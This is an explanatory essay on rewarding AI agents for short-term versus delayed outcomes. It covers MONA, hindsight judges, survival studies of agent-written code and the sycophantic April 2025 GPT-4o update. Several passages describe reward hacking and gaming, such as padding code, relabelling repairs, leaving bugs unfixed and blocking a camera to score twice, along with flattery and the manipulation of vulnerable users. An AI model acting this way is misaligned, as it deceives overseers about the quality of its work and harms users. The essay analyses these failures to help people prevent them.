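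Filan's other example was an agent that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue a goal. The overseer might approve of the goal and correctly expect success, even if they could not foresee the methods. Forbidding such delegation would be difficult, because asking a colleague for help is also a kind of delegation. Lindner had no general answer to how developers should construct approval.

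### What the method gives up

MONA won't reward a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant, so training on their approval would probably not have taught it.

Training on forward-looking approval may limit an agent's performance less than this suggests. Lindner says he often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself, so an agent trained on his approval could become a better researcher than he is. An agent also provably does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the reward the expert would go on to earn and training works perfectly. Filan suggested measuring how far an agent can surpass its overseer by training a Go program on the approval of a program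 that plays like a strong amateur.

Developers must also decide how much work counts as one step. Very large steps are hard to judge, and they let the agent carry out a whole trick before anyone scores it. Lindner would choose the largest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or do anything else irreversible. He notes that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is already close to MONA, because each answer gets its own score. For a research agent, a developer might score each hour of work by its approach instead of each day of work by its result.

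Smaller steps don't make consequences arrive sooner, however. Installing patch A takes a few minutes, and the disk still fills in month six.

A shorter horizon is also not always safer. Lindner gives an example with two paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other with −1, 10 and −100. The first path is better, with a total of 91 against −91. An agent that counts only the first reward picks the better path, as does one that counts all three, but an agent that counts two compares −9 with 9 and picks the worse path. In *MONA*, a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also warn that an agent with long-term goals of its own might take a single step that commits it to a later plan, even though training gave it no reason to.

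In early 2025, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for existing agents because they thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it caused catastrophic harm. They designed MONA for agents whose reward hacking people could no longer reliably detect.

### A partial reproduction

Lindner most wanted to see MONA tested on realistic agents, such as coding agents that developers want to improve, and on models that reason at length before answering. Heath studied a different open question by replacing the grid's perfect approval with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the chance that it belonged to the trick. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

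In the best run, the agent never used the trick of blocking the camera and scoring twice, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of reward hacking is weak evidence of safety. The learned-approval runs used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought back the reward hacking.

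The classifiers also learned from examples of the trick, which somebody had to identify. Identifying them is easy on a grid, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer doesn't know what the trick looks like. Heath reran the simpler version of the original grid experiment, took the neural-network results from the released data, and didn't reproduce the programming or loan environments.

### Judging a step after seeing what followed

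MONA's overseer judges a step before seeing where it leads. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seeing the rest of an attempt helps judges. The study covered three decision models, which answer a question with a choice or a probability instead of free text, and three general language models that answered the same questions. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent acts through text commands, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

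The models often chose badly when one step had to come before another. When the task was to put a heated mug on a table, they tended to put it there without heating it first. A decision model called JEV completed only 42.9% of the household tasks when it chose the actions itself.

Liu and colleagues then had the models rate how much recorded actions had helped. For actions taken at such decision points in attempts that eventually succeeded, JEV's average rating rose from 0.41 when it saw only the attempt up to that action to 0.59 when it saw the whole attempt. All six models gave higher ratings when they saw the whole attempt. By itself, this could just mean that seeing the success led the models to raise every score.

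A second test makes this less likely. In 462 household attempts, JEV rated actions that completed part of the task and actions that changed nothing. Useful actions scored only 0.05 higher than useless ones in the same attempt when JEV was asked whether the task would succeed, but 0.36 higher when it was asked whether each action had helped. JEV saw the whole attempt both times, so the benefit of hindsight depended heavily on the question.

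In one attempt, the agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. JEV rated three of the steps as follows.

| Step | Seen up to the action | With its immediate result | With the whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Seeing the immediate result made JEV more confident that putting the cold mug away had helped, and slightly less confident that opening the microwave had. Only later steps corrected this. A six-month score for patch C has the same weakness, because the extra evidence arrives before the consequences that matter. In a discussion of the MONA blog post, one reply recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action to prevent careless errors. That should catch a click on the wrong link, but the mug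 example suggests it won't always help the overseer judge preparatory actions.

### Training on ratings with hindsight

Liu and colleagues also used JEV's ratings to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The usual training signal gave every action in an attempt the same credit, based on the attempt's final result. They added 0.5 × (s − s̄) to this signal, where s is JEV's rating of the action and s̄ is the average rating over a group of attempts at the same task.

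| Training signal | Household tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Plus "will it succeed?", seen up to the action | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Plus "did it help?", seen up to the action | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Plus "will it succeed?", whole attempt | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Plus "did it help?", whole attempt | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The trained model did far better on the household tasks than JEV had. A judge doesn't need to be able to carry out a task to give useful feedback on it, which is encouraging for human overseers. Querying JEV cost $22 to $30 per training run.

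Hindsight had a fairly small advantage over the best ratings without it: 3.9 percentage points for household tasks and 3.7 for shopping. The advantage was larger for household tasks with a required order, where agents trained with the best kind of rating completed 86.8% of tasks, at least 6.9 points more than with any of the other three. The researchers tested each trained model three times, but those tests don't show how much the results would vary if the model were trained again. The figures for training on the final result alone come from an earlier study.

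These ratings depend on what the agent's actions led to, and the MONA paper advises overseers against judging actions that way. A judge who saw a complete attempt at the order system might conclude that the late alarm had helped, since the patch went on to score 10. The agent has less room for such tricks in ALFWorld, because a program checks whether the mug is hot and in the right place. The experiment is good evidence that hindsight helps when success is well defined, but it doesn't test whether hindsight encourages reward hacking when the measurement is flawed.

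### Judges that see only the past

Judges can be quite accurate about the errors they report even without later information. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had language models look for errors in the work of customer-service and data-analysis agents. The judges examined each step separately, using only the information the agent had at that point and the action it took. Human experts, who could see the whole attempt, reviewed the reported errors.

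The experts fully agreed with 555 of the 1,131 reports, or 49%. In another 289, the judge had found a real error but explained it badly, and in the remaining 287 there was no error at that step. For the strongest judge, Pisupati and colleagues report about 88% agreement on where the errors were and 65% on the reasons.

In *Counsel*, the judge GPT-OSS-120B raised false alarms in 41% of its reports with little reasoning and in 16% with more, although it saw nothing beyond the current step in either case. Developers can therefore improve immediate judgements considerably without waiting for later steps. *Counsel* can't show how much hindsight would have added, because none of its judges saw those steps.

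The experts also reviewed only errors that a judge had reported, so the study measures how often reports are right but not how many errors the judges missed. Missed errors matter more for late consequences, since a judge who sees nothing wrong with patch A produces no report to check.

### Thirty actions and six months

Liu and colleagues limited each attempt to 30 actions for household tasks and 15 for shopping tasks. They leave longer tasks, such as software engineering, as an open question. At one minute per action, 30 actions would take half an hour, and six months is about 8,800 times as long.

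The records also contain different kinds of information. Everything that determines whether the mug task succeeds happens during the recorded attempt, and the agent causes nearly all of it. The record for patch A would end on the first afternoon, months before the orders that determine whether the disk fills up.

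## What happens to AI-written code after it is accepted

Software projects keep the long-term records that those experiments lacked. A version control system saves every change to a program, along with its date, its author and the exact lines it added or removed. Researchers can therefore trace a line that an agent wrote and find out how long it lasted, who changed it and often why.

Studies of accepted AI-written code usually start from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can discuss and test before merging them into the main version of the code. The decision to merge is an immediate judgement. Rejected pull requests never reach the main version, so the record of what happens afterwards covers only merged code.

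### Measuring how long a line lasts

The standard tool for studying how long accepted code lasts is survival analysis, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients live after a treatment. It must account for censoring, where observation ends before the event of interest. If a line of code hasn't changed by the last day of the data, researchers know only that it lasted at least that long.

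Suppose a project merges 100 lines, and people change 10 of them within a month. Another 30 were merged only a month before the data ends, so their later changes are unknown. Of the remaining 60, people change 12 over the next two months. Survival analysis multiplies the shares that survived each period, counting only lines still under observation, so the estimated share surviving three months is 90/100 × 48/60 = 72%. Treating the 30 lines as survivors would give 78%, and leaving them out would give 69%.

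Researchers usually compare two groups by reporting a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that a line still unchanged by a given day will change on that day. If 10 in every 1,000 surviving human lines change on some day and the hazard ratio for agents is 0.8, then 8 in every 1,000 surviving agent lines change that day. A ratio below 1 means that agents' lines last longer than human lines.

Most of the studies estimate this ratio with a Cox model. Leaving out corrections for things like the size of the change, the model is

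h(t) = h_r(t) × exp(β × agent),

where h_r(t) is the usual hazard in project r at t days after the merge, and agent is 1 for an agent's line and 0 for a person's. The hazard ratio is exp(β). Giving each project its own h_r(t) means that the model compares agents' lines only with human lines in the same project. Without this, agents that happened to work on fast-changing projects would appear to write short-lived code.

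### Do agents' lines change sooner?

The software analytics company GitClear had reported that, as AI assistants spread, developers were reverting or updating more of their new code within two weeks. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested whether agents' code is this short-lived. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests that 215 open-source projects had merged by the end of July 2025. Five agents accounted for about half of the pull requests: GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The researchers looked for the first change to each line up to the end of December, so every line had at least five months in which to change.

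Agents' lines changed no sooner than human lines. When each pull request counted equally, 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines changed, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). When each line counted equally, the ratio was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), and the difference was no longer significant.

The two results differ because a few enormous pull requests contain a large share of the lines. Rahman and colleagues give an example with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which never change. In this example, 91% of the lines changed but only 1% of the pull requests did. Counting pull requests equally makes more sense for judging an agent's typical work, while a company that pays for maintenance may care more about lines.

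The difference between agents and people also took time to appear. The hazard ratio was 1.01 in the first two weeks, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards, so a two-week evaluation would have found no difference. However, projects merged most of the Copilot and Codex pull requests about two months later than the human ones, so the later part of the comparison covers different months of the year. When the researchers compared only code from the same project and the same month, the ratio for the agents other than Devin was 0.96, with a wide interval from 0.74 to 1.24. The agents' apparent advantage may therefore be partly due to when their code was merged.

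### What someone could have predicted at the merge

Rahman and colleagues also tried to predict these changes from information available on the day of the merge. One model used only a file's size and its number of changes in the previous three months. Given one file that changed again and one that didn't, it ranked the first as more likely to change 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used the words in the code were right 70% of the time.

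Predicting when a file would change was much harder. The researchers sorted the files that did change into four groups, from those that changed within a day to those that lasted over a month. Their best models scored 0.31 on a measure that rewards finding each group's members and leaving out other files, while random guessing scores 0.25. The models also could not pick out which lines would change, since ranking lines by length worked just as well.

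A language-model judge that read the whole project might do better than these models, but the study didn't test one. Some changes would still be hard to predict, however well the judge read code. Developers often change a line because a customer wants a new feature or another company has altered its software, and there may be no sign of either when the code is merged.

### Changes that repair a fault

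A developer can score an agent better by measuring how often people have to repair its code than by measuring how many of its lines survive, because people may change good lines and leave faulty ones in place.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked lines of code written by agents and humans in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and sorted later changes by purpose. They found no clear difference in how often the lines were changed overall, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 for agent lines relative to human lines (interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agent lines had a higher rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, with a hazard ratio of 1.49 (interval 1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. These extra fixes have little effect on the overall rate because most changes don't fix bugs.

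The statistical model is necessary because agent and human lines differed in age and in how they were spread across projects. By simple counting, 75.8% of agent lines survived to the end of the data, compared with 65.6% of human lines, but the agent lines were newer on average and so had had less time to change.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for repairs to whole pull requests. For each merged pull request, they collected later ones labeled as fixes that the same project merged within 30 days and that edited at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether each candidate repaired something the original had introduced. A human reviewer checked 100 pairs and agreed with 54 of the 60 fixes the model reported. The model's verification matters a lot, because 22.9% of agents' pull requests had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a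 verified one.

In the period with data on both agent and human pull requests, 3.68% of agents' pull requests needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of humans'. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes made within a month came in the first week, so even a short delay before evaluation would reveal many of them.

The number of commits (separately saved changes) in a pull request is known at the merge and was associated with later fixes. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. If 3% of pull requests with one commit needed a fix, about 16% of those with ten would. Many commits may only mean that the task was large or difficult, but a judge could still use the count to decide which work to examine more closely.

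Review may also help. Xia and Miller found that in projects that merged 10 percentage points more of their pull requests without review, the hazard ratio for agent code was about 6% higher on average. This result barely reached statistical significance, and the six project characteristics they examined together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip reviews may also differ in other ways, such as the work they give to agents.

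### Why the results seem to clash

The studies appear to disagree about whether agents write worse code than people, but they measured different events.

| Study | Event | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Any change to a line, pull requests weighted equally | Hazard ratio 0.83 |
| Xia and Miller | Any change to a line | Hazard ratio 1.11, not significant |
| Xia and Miller | Corrective change to a line | Hazard ratio 1.49 |
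| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fix to a pull request within 30 days | Odds ratio 1.62 |

All four results could be true of the same code. If an agent adds 200 lines and someone fixes a serious bug by changing one of them, the pull request needed a fix even though 99.5% of its lines survive.

Studies also appear to differ on who repairs the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that the agent that wrote the code also opened 69.6% of the pull requests verified as fixing it within 30 days. In the *Will It Survive?* dataset, people made 87.7% of the commits that first changed agents' lines, but that figure covers changes for any purpose over at least five months. An agent can therefore do most of the early repairs to its own code while people do most of the later maintenance.

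The 87.7% comes from *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), in which the researchers re-examined the same lines to see how much their conclusions depended on their methods. They considered nine choices, such as how to follow a line through later versions, whether a change of name or formatting counts, and how to calculate the uncertainty. They ran 88 combinations of the choices that affect survival, 44 for Devin and 44 for the other four agents.

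For the other four agents, which usually work under a developer's supervision, 42 of the 44 estimates were below 1. Their lines of code lasted significantly longer than human-written lines in 24 of the analyses and for a significantly shorter time in one. Most of this advantage came from Copilot.

The result for Devin depended on the method, because a single pull request contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and only 4.8% of the lines in that pull request changed. The table shows how this affected the comparison between Devin's code and human code across all projects.

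| How Devin's code counts | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Each line equally | 0.90 |
| Each pull request equally | 1.19 |
| Each block of consecutive lines equally | 1.56 |
| Each line equally, only code with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 |

The last figure looks worse for Devin because requiring eight months of follow-up excluded the more recent pull requests, including the enormous one. When the researchers excluded the same pull requests but followed the rest for only 150 days, the ratio was 1.72, so the last figure isn't evidence that Devin's code gets worse with age.

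Their other main finding is that treating every line as independent can produce a confidence interval about 50 times too narrow. Lines in the same project often change together, as when someone reformats a whole folder, so 10,000 lines may carry little more information than a few dozen. Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code in 15 of 22 cross-project comparisons when the researchers treated lines as independent, but in only 3 when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Shuffling the labels at random produced about as many.

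None of the within-project analyses found a significant difference between Devin's code and human code. But only 31 projects had both, so the comparison could reliably detect only hazard ratios below 0.32 or above 3.13. If Devin's lines changed twice as fast as human lines, the study could have missed it.

The result on bug fixes also depends on how researchers classify them. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the hazard ratio for bug fixes was 0.68 when they classified changes by keywords in the commit message and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither figure was statistically significant. The language models agreed with human labels far better than the keyword rules did, so 1.37 deserves more weight. It is also close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. Agents' merged code from this period therefore seems to have changed about as often as human code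 overall but probably needed somewhat more repairs.

These results describe fairly old agents. The pull requests in both of Rahman and colleagues' studies and in *Who Finishes the Job?* date from July 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable models. The supposedly human pull requests used for comparison also included some automated work. Of 200 that Rahman and colleagues sampled, an estimated 5.5% showed signs of AI-written code or descriptions, and 21% came from automated programs such as those that update software libraries.

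### When a line counts as gone

The measurements discussed so far treat a line of code's life as ending when the line is first changed. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) shows how much such measurements depend on that definition. The study covers 32.5 million lines written by people and AI systems in 120 TypeScript projects, so its results are about the measurement, not AI agents in particular.

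When a developer moves a function to another file or renames a variable from "cnt" to "count", a simple comparison of the two versions lists the old lines as deleted and the new ones as added, although the code is still in the program. Gurov matched deleted lines with similar new ones and found that 8.3 million of the lines listed as deleted had survived, 1.8 million in another file and 6.5 million in rewritten form. Half of all lines disappear within 1.3 years if moved and rewritten lines count as deleted, and within 3.0 years if they count as surviving. The true figure is probably somewhat lower than 3.0, because Gurov's checks suggest that the matching missed about a quarter of real deletions.

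A single outcome also covers very different events. The following is what happened first to the lines in one of Gurov's samples, counting an edit as large if it deletes or rewrites more than 20 lines of a file.

| First event | Share of lines |
|---|---|
| Deleted along with the whole file | 15.3% |
| Deleted in a large edit | 10.3% |
| Deleted in a small edit | 8.2% |
| Rewritten in a small edit | 12.3% |
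| Rewritten in a large edit | 5.0% |
| Only reformatted | 2.6% |
| None before the data ended | 46.3% |

When a company drops a feature, it deletes thousands of good lines of code along with the bad ones. Of the lines that one commit added and that were later deleted, about two thirds were deleted together in a single commit. Such a deletion usually reflects the company's plans more than it reflects on whoever wrote the lines. A small edit a few weeks after the merge is more likely to be about the line itself.

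The distinction also matters for prediction. Gurov trained models on details available when each line first appeared, such as how many lines the commit had added to the file. For small local edits, the models ranked two lines from the same project correctly about 71% of the time. For removal with a file or in a large edit, they managed about 55%, which is little better than guessing. Treating every change as the same event gave about 56%. Gurov had earlier used such a combined measure to conclude that a line's future can't be predicted from its beginnings, and now considers that conclusion wrong. Rahman and colleagues also counted every kind of change together, which may be one reason their models predicted timing so poorly.

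Even the better predictions of which lines will be revised are only modestly accurate. After setting aside obvious cases such as leftover debugging messages, Gurov found that developers revised 49% of the new lines predicted to be in the riskiest 1% within a year, compared with 21% of new lines in general. A judge that flagged the riskiest lines would find revised code more often than one that picked lines at random, but it would still be wrong about half of the lines it flagged.

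Such a model is also easy to overestimate. When Gurov divided the lines between training and testing by file, lines from the same commit ended up in both sets, and the model ranked removals correctly 83% of the time. When Gurov trained it on older lines and tested it on newer ones, the figure fell to 72%. A developer who wants to use a model's forecasts as rewards needs to test it on newer lines, because the agent's next patch will always be newer than the training data.

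### Warnings that were there on the first day

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tracked specific faults rather than lines of code. They used static analysis, which checks code for suspicious patterns without running it, to compare the code before and after each of about 302,600 commits that AI tools had written or helped to write. They found 484,366 new issues. About 89% were code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain, such as unused variables. The rest were possible errors and security weaknesses.

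Of the 464,900 issues that could be tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The researchers didn't include a human comparison group because developers often use AI without leaving a trace in the record, so this figure alone can't show whether AI tools leave behind more problems than people do. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they added (432,748), but they added more errors and security weaknesses than they removed.

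Liu and colleagues count an issue as resolved even when someone deletes the whole file, so some of the 77.3% that disappeared may have been in code that was dropped, like Gurov's features, rather than repaired. The share of issues that survive also doesn't fall steadily with age. It was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. Perhaps developers fix most of what they will ever fix within a few weeks, but the age groups may also differ in the projects and tools they contain.

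Xia and Miller found that, per line of source code, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many security-related warnings as human commits, and 1.51 times as many of the most serious kind.

These faults differ from patch A's full disk because a program found them by comparing the code just before and just after the commit. In one case, Devin added a call to a variable that didn't exist, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. In another, Devin added a web request in December 2024 without a time limit, which can leave a program waiting forever if the other server doesn't answer. The request was still there when the researchers checked. Although the harm from such faults may come late, a judge with an ordinary checking tool could have lowered the reward straight away.

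Such tools also raise false alarms. Two of the researchers checked a sample of reported issues and found that about 86% were real. An agent rewarded for a clean report would therefore spend some of its effort avoiding harmless patterns.

### Testing maintenance directly

Studies of existing projects can't fully separate the quality of the code from the kind of work people give to agents. For example, Rahman and colleagues found that 35.6% of the lines from Copilot and the other supervised agents were in test files, compared with 24.1% of human lines, and test files change less often. Their result held when they corrected for this, but other differences, such as task difficulty, may remain.

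In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added the same feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who developed them further without AI. They found no consistent difference in how easily the new participants could build on code written with and without AI.

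This study tests maintainability more directly than counting surviving lines does, because someone had to change the code. Its results are reassuring about developers who use an assistant and remain in charge of the code. They are weaker evidence about agents that write whole pull requests, and a single round of further development can't show problems that build up slowly.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests that build-up. Agents have to keep extending their own code as new requirements arrive, over 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. The best agent passed only 14.8% of the checkpoints, and none solved a whole problem. The code also became more repetitive, and more of its complexity was concentrated in a few places. Both changes happened faster than in a sample of human-maintained projects. Asking the agents for better code improved the first version but didn't stop the decline.

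The agents in that benchmark date from March 2026 or earlier, and the pass rate has probably risen since. The decline matters more for scoring, since a judge who saw only the first version would have missed it. The experiment's successive tasks can also show within hours that a design is hard to extend, which might otherwise take months to become obvious.

Some evidence suggests a similar decline in real projects. A study by He et al. examined 807 projects that had adopted Cursor. According to Xia and Miller's summary, development sped up for a while, but complexity and static-analysis warnings rose and stayed high, which eventually slowed the projects down. A company that measured only the first few weeks would have judged the tool a success because the slowdown came later.

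In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to have agents redo fixes that people made before 2021 and compare how the two versions of each project develop over successive releases. Because agents and people would work on the same problems, the comparison would be much less affected by differences in the tasks they are usually given.

### Rewarding code for surviving

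A developer could use this record for training by rewarding an agent based on the share of its lines still unchanged after six months. None of these studies trained an agent this way, but their results suggest what such an agent would learn.

An agent could most easily earn a higher score by writing code where few people work. Rahman and colleagues found that lines changed sooner in files with many recent changes and later in test files. An agent could therefore put a new function in a rarely edited file, even if it belonged in a frequently edited one, or copy existing code into a new file instead of improving the original.

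An agent could also raise its score by adding padding. If a task needs 20 lines and people later change 10 of them, the agent scores 50%. If it adds another 180 useless lines that nobody changes, it scores 95%. Weighting each pull request equally doesn't prevent this, because the padding is inside the pull request.

The reward would also favour code that nobody uses over code that people build on. Developers change a popular feature because customers keep asking for more from it, while an unused feature can go untouched for years. Code that nobody understands may last just as long because people are afraid to change it.

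The agent might not be penalized even for a serious fault, because engineers could repair patch A by adding a new clean-up program elsewhere, which would leave every line of the patch in place.

Counting verified fixes would be better, because it excludes new features and reformatting. But the agent often writes the fixes itself, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues consider only pull requests labelled as fixes. An agent could learn to describe its repairs as improvements, or to leave its own bugs unfixed. A developer could reduce the incentive by having an independent judge review all later changes, whatever their labels.

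Some early follow-ups aren't repairs. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 cases in which Devin had changed its own code and found that 14 continued the original work, by finishing the same task or moving on to the next in a series. Penalising every quick follow-up would teach an agent to submit one huge pull request instead of several small ones that people can review.

Verified fixes are also rare, so comparing their rates takes a lot of data. If one version of an agent needs fixes for 3.68% of its pull requests and another for 2.34%, the developer needs about 1,300 pull requests from each before the expected difference is twice its standard error. A large company can collect that many, but the comparison reveals little about any single patch. Both comparisons and plain counts also ignore how bad each failure was, so a misspelt label and a lost customer database each count as one fix.

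## Products tuned on users' quick reactions

Training a coding agent on later fixes is still only an idea, but companies already train live products on what users do in the first minutes or hours. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each described the results.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

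OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, made changes to memory and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

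Before the release, the company had three kinds of evidence:

- Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. None of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares them with the rest, the users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

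OpenAI followed the users' reactions and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided that the model was behaving badly and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers' immediate judgement was a better guide than the users' recorded reactions. However, one episode can't show how often such testers object to a good model, so OpenAI's mistake is clearer now than it was at the time.

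OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

### How approval can rise while benefit falls

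Suppose 100 people show a chatbot their business plans, of which 80 are sound and 20 have a serious flaw. A frank model praises the sound plans and points out the flaws in the rest. It gets a thumbs-up from 60% of the people with sound plans and 20% of the others, or 52 in total. A flattering model praises every plan and gets a thumbs-up from 60% of everyone, or 60 in total.

If half of the people with flawed plans would have listened to a warning and saved $10,000 each, the flattering model costs the group $100,000. The losses come months later, and hardly anyone goes back to change an old rating. Training therefore favours the flattering model, which gets 8 more thumbs-ups per 100 conversations.

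The main reward can prevent this if it carries enough weight. Suppose the frank model averages 0.04 higher on the main reward, while the flattering model scores 0.08 higher on clicks. If the clicks have weight w, the frank model leads by 0.04 − 0.08w, so it wins only when w is below 0.5.

Several small changes can have the same effect. If three changes each move the comparison 0.015 towards flattery, the frank model, which leads by 0.04, still wins when each change is tested alone but loses when the developer combines all three. Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o, though OpenAI hasn't published the numbers needed to check.

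Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, researchers trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable.

### Return visits favoured the same version

OpenAI might still have favoured the sycophantic version of ChatGPT if it had waited for a later measurement. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the sycophantic version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. A reward for daily return visits would therefore have favoured HH too. People return to a chatbot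 both because it is useful and because they have come to depend on it.

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the journalists that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the problem. The journalists also report that the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

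OpenAI still uses return visits as a measure of success. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) sensibly argues that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, but also treats daily, weekly and monthly returns as evidence of usefulness. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

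In December 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman asked employees for "better use of user signals" (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that such signals had given daily use a "wow" bump. The article also reports that early versions trained heavily on these signals improved little on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning.

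### Hearts and farewells

Meta ran a more controlled test. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's reply with a heart, which about one message in 1,000 receives. They added this prediction to rewards for helpfulness and safety, then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot.

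| Weight of the heart reward | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to a friendly message at the end of a conversation, so training made goodbyes more common. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, especially when the user's message was unclear. It received 28% more hearts, or about 28 extra per 100,000 messages, which seems too small a gain to justify a 16% drop in helpfulness.

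Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave them were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days after their first day. This held after the researchers controlled for factors such as how many messages people sent on the first day. But people who already like a chatbot may both send hearts and come back, so a model that gets more hearts won't necessarily bring more people back. The researchers recognise that a chatbot that says goodbye too early could even drive users away.

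*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), by another team at Meta, describes chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators, but the team also selected training examples by predicting whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would send another message within ten minutes. Selecting for another message would favor a question or a cliffhanger over an early goodbye.

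The team tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased how often and how much people chatted. The exception was version 12, even though the reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons based on users' conversations. In the live test, people chatted about as often as before, and engagement among those who chatted fell by 2.9%.

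Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning. This is good evidence that a week of real outcomes can show when an immediate score is misleading. But the main outcomes measured engagement, so a chatbot could pass the same test because people use it more, even if they benefit less from it.

### Feedback within an hour

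Cursor's users can often see whether the product has worked. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In the paper's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

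Each round of training took 1.5 to 2 hours, including the time to collect users' reactions. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of programming, users would accept about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and be interrupted less often.

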